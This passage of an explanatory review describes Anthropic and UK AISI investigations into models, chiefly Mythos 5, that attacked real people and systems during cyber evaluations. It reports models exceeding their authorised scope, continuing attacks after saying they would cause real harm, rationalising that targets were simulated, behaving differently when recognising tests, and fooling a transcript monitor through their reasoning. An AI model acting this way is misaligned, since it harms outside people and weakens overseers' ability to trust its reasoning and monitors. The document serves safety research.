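Replays from a slightly earlier point also showed no significant change in behaviour. In one continuation, the model wrote that the package index looked real, "or a very complete simulation", and went ahead anyway.

When the investigators made a blunter edit, inserting a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So the distinction between real and simulated affected its behaviour only when the text left no room for doubt. A version of the July story could still hold if the model had only weakly doubted that it was in a simulation in the first set of replays, because it could write that a target "might be real" while thinking it probably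 wasn't. But the simple version, in which an honest mistake explains the attack, predicts at least some fall in attacks when the evidence changes and the model acknowledges it.

The investigators also tried adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well it worked depended on how recently the model had read it:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
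|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. This explanation relies less on beliefs or motives than any other in the assessment. Investigators could test it further by putting three turns of harmless, unrelated work between the reminder and the decision. If momentum was the cause, the reminder should no longer be weakened, but if the cause was distance in the text, it should be weakened just as much.

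All of these replays started partway through, with the model's earlier behaviour in its context. The experiments therefore measure how easily new evidence could stop an attack already under way, and provide less evidence about why it began.

### Weak evidence from the activations

Anthropic then searched Mythos 5's activations for signs of doubt that did not appear in its written output. One tool, the template lens or T-lens, compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. If the activation resembles the average for "perhaps", the T-lens gives that word a high score, even if the model goes on to write a different one.

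In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words such as "perhaps" and "probably" had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The sentences contained no such hedges. Similarly, of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions suggesting that the environment was real, even though the surrounding text did not raise this possibility.

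The investigators call this evidence weak and inconclusive. The difference on the T-lens is small, and single words are hard to interpret. As in the auditing game, the NLA's verbalizer may also add knowledge of its own. Since fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the tool outputs to be real, the verbalizer might have recognised a real payment page from the contents of an activation, even if the original model had not. Running the same NLA on a session in a convincing simulation would help test this. If its descriptions referred to that environment as real about as often, the 44 descriptions would be weak evidence about hidden doubts.

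The NLA also described some of the model's answers to questions as rationalisations. Anthropic counted an answer only if at least three of five NLA runs produced such descriptions for ten or more tokens, and 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) qualified. Anthropic points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

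A second model, which Anthropic used internally for research, provided a slightly better comparison. In 210 answers it said it would not act against a real target but then carried on with its task, and 10 of these qualified as rationalisations. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The strength of that control depends on how many such answers there were. If there were only 15, a signal that appears in 5% of such answers would have an almost 50% chance of being absent from all of them.

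### Three models and three explanations

The July story had covered three incidents at once. The September experiments separated them, because the models responded to different changes.

The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It also read the evidence with a bias, judging 31% of its observations to be signs of a real system, while fresh copies of the model judged 66% to be. But when it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

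When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, although a reader of the transcript might credit it with a conscience. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

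The simulation story never fitted Claude Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was a real company. The company shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise, and the model assumed that it had permission. When the investigators asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission and whether this covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had no permission.

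| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% of replays |
| | Its reasoning starts with a neutral statement | Stopped in 14% |
| | Its reasoning starts by stating that the target is real | Stopped in 100% |
| | Its reasoning starts by stating that the internet is simulated | Stopped in 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the target in about 69% |
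| | A record shows that the business has existed for years | Acted in about 67% |
| | A banner forbids access | Acted in about 23%, mostly by reading data |
| | A note from the operator forbids access | Acted in 0% |

The account based on permission correctly predicted how Opus 4.7 would behave. Evidence that the target was real had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, since it had already accepted this, but evidence that it lacked permission had a large effect. A mistaken assumption about authorisation therefore explains its actions fairly well, although the model was also careless, questioning who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

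Statements about reality in the internal model's own reasoning controlled what it did. The task was also part of the problem. The target had shut down automatically, which made the exercise impossible, and the model had no way to quit. When the investigators gave it a command to end the task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing the target. As with shutdown resistance, a gap in the instructions explains some behaviour that at first looks like determination.

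### Biased reasoning as a psychological description

Anthropic's revised explanation is that the models showed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying what the model is doing. This is better supported than the July story, which described the model as honestly mistaken, but it is still a narrative account because it explains the behaviour through a character, now one that rationalises its actions.

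Part of the definition can be measured without making claims about the model's psychology. Mythos 5 interpreted the same outputs differently in context and in isolation, and the difference favoured continuing. The claim that it did so to justify its actions goes beyond this measurement, because a habit of repeating an earlier conclusion would produce a similar pattern. Training in simulated environments, where "this is simulated" is usually true, might also do so. Anthropic asks what it means for a model to hold a belief, and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about this and about what the evidence meant.

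Anthropic also looked for a cause in training, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had done for the Russian replies, but found no equivalent of the mistranslated examples. Mildly biased reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common as training continued. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that a website was simulated.

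The clearest causal evidence came from training two versions of the model from the same midpoint. One received more exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left such exercises out of the released model partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. The comparison shows that the exercises reduce biased reasoning, which is useful to know even though the cause of that reasoning remains unknown.

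Anthropic also tested a monitor, another language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 session. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were involved.

### An outside investigation

UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on 28 July 2026. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real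 person's software project and referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI and Anthropic shared their findings with each other but published separate analyses in October. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model received after a compaction. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

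With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. This fits Anthropic's finding that information influences the model less when it isn't the last thing the model has read, although the two teams studied different incidents.

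Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Whether an attack might cause harm and whether a person is real are different questions, so neither answer alone shows what a model "believes".

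Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the quality of the models' arguments. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence for either conclusion. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability does not explain the difference.

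They conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", most likely driven by a tendency to complete its task. The one-sidedness is some evidence for this, but the maintainer really was human, so a bad argument for that conclusion would have been easier to overlook. A better test would reverse the incentive by giving the model a task it can complete only if it concludes that a simulated person is real. Motivated reasoning should then produce bad arguments that the person is real, while a general expectation of being in a simulation should still produce arguments that they are not.

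Another result limits how much motivated reasoning can explain. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the question of harm may never have come up, in which case there was no concern to rationalise.

### Disagreement about the newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the behaviour was common. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and the later Claude models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less.

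Anthropic's newer models did worse in the company's own simulations. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These simulations covered more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour. Both teams found an improvement, but the measured rate of harm depended heavily on the test.

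Anthropic suggests that better training led to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues are unwilling to conclude this, because the newer Claude models recognised much more often that they were in a test of alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs.

Anthropic is also cautious because, in its simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. They might have behaved better with real targets. AISI's investigators still recommend treating such actions as important evidence of misalignment, because models sometimes write that they are in a simulation when they are not.

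Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents in its assessment. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. AISI arranged for METR to review its incident too. Outside access matters here because the July account excused the model and came from the model's own company.

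### Why two laboratories changed direction

Interpretability research long had the more ambitious aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes disappointment with the field's progress, including the team's own. SAEs still left large errors, and backup mechanisms made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that had become most important, large models writing long chains of thought and using tools over many steps.

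Models had also begun to do things worth investigating, such as behaving differently in tests. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers edited the model's activations to subtract a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

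DeepMind's team concluded from this that partial understanding can be enough, and that researchers should try simple methods first and measure success on a concrete task. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reproduce activations more accurately, without learning much about what SAEs were good for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda gives a reason for it that applies directly to incidents. If a model puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, it might be malicious or merely confused, and Nanda doesn't expect a proper response unless someone can make a rigorous case about what happened and why.

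In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, some readers objected. One argued that major scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. Another replied that most progress is incremental. DeepMind's team had described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, not as useless. The objection has some merit for the study of incidents, because investigators can only use tools that already exist, and those tools were often developed for other reasons. The attribution graph used in the 491 case, for example, came out of the more ambitious programme.

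*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the incidents, because investigating them often depends on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another was that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

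In September, Anthropic still trusted written reasoning and answers to questions more than its readings of activations. If written reasoning reveals less in newer models, future investigators will have to rely more on those less trusted readings, or on edits and replays, which don't depend on the model reporting honestly.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports usually describe investigations that succeeded. The Russian replies and the 491 case show that an NLA can suggest a hypothesis that other evidence then supports, but two successes don't show how many of its suggestions were wrong. Measuring that would require a record of every hypothesis investigators took from the tool, including those they dropped. The auditing games with planted motives are less realistic, but they provide a success rate.

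One transcript also gives little evidence of how often a model behaves in a certain way. If nobody had replayed the internal research model's decision to stop, it would have looked like a dependable safeguard. But models may notice that the tools in a replay are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues had to exclude GPT-6 Astra from their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often. Both teams also relied on language models to classify most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err in the same direction in both conditions.

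The investigators knew how each incident had ended before they chose their experiments, which makes it easier to find an account that fits. "Biased reasoning" can fit many results after the fact. It covers both Mythos 5 acknowledging a real target and continuing, which counts as disregarding the evidence, and Mythos 5 denying that the target is real, which counts as explaining the evidence away. A stricter test would be to take a transcript nobody has analysed, write down how often the model should stop after each kind of edit under each account, and only then run the replays.
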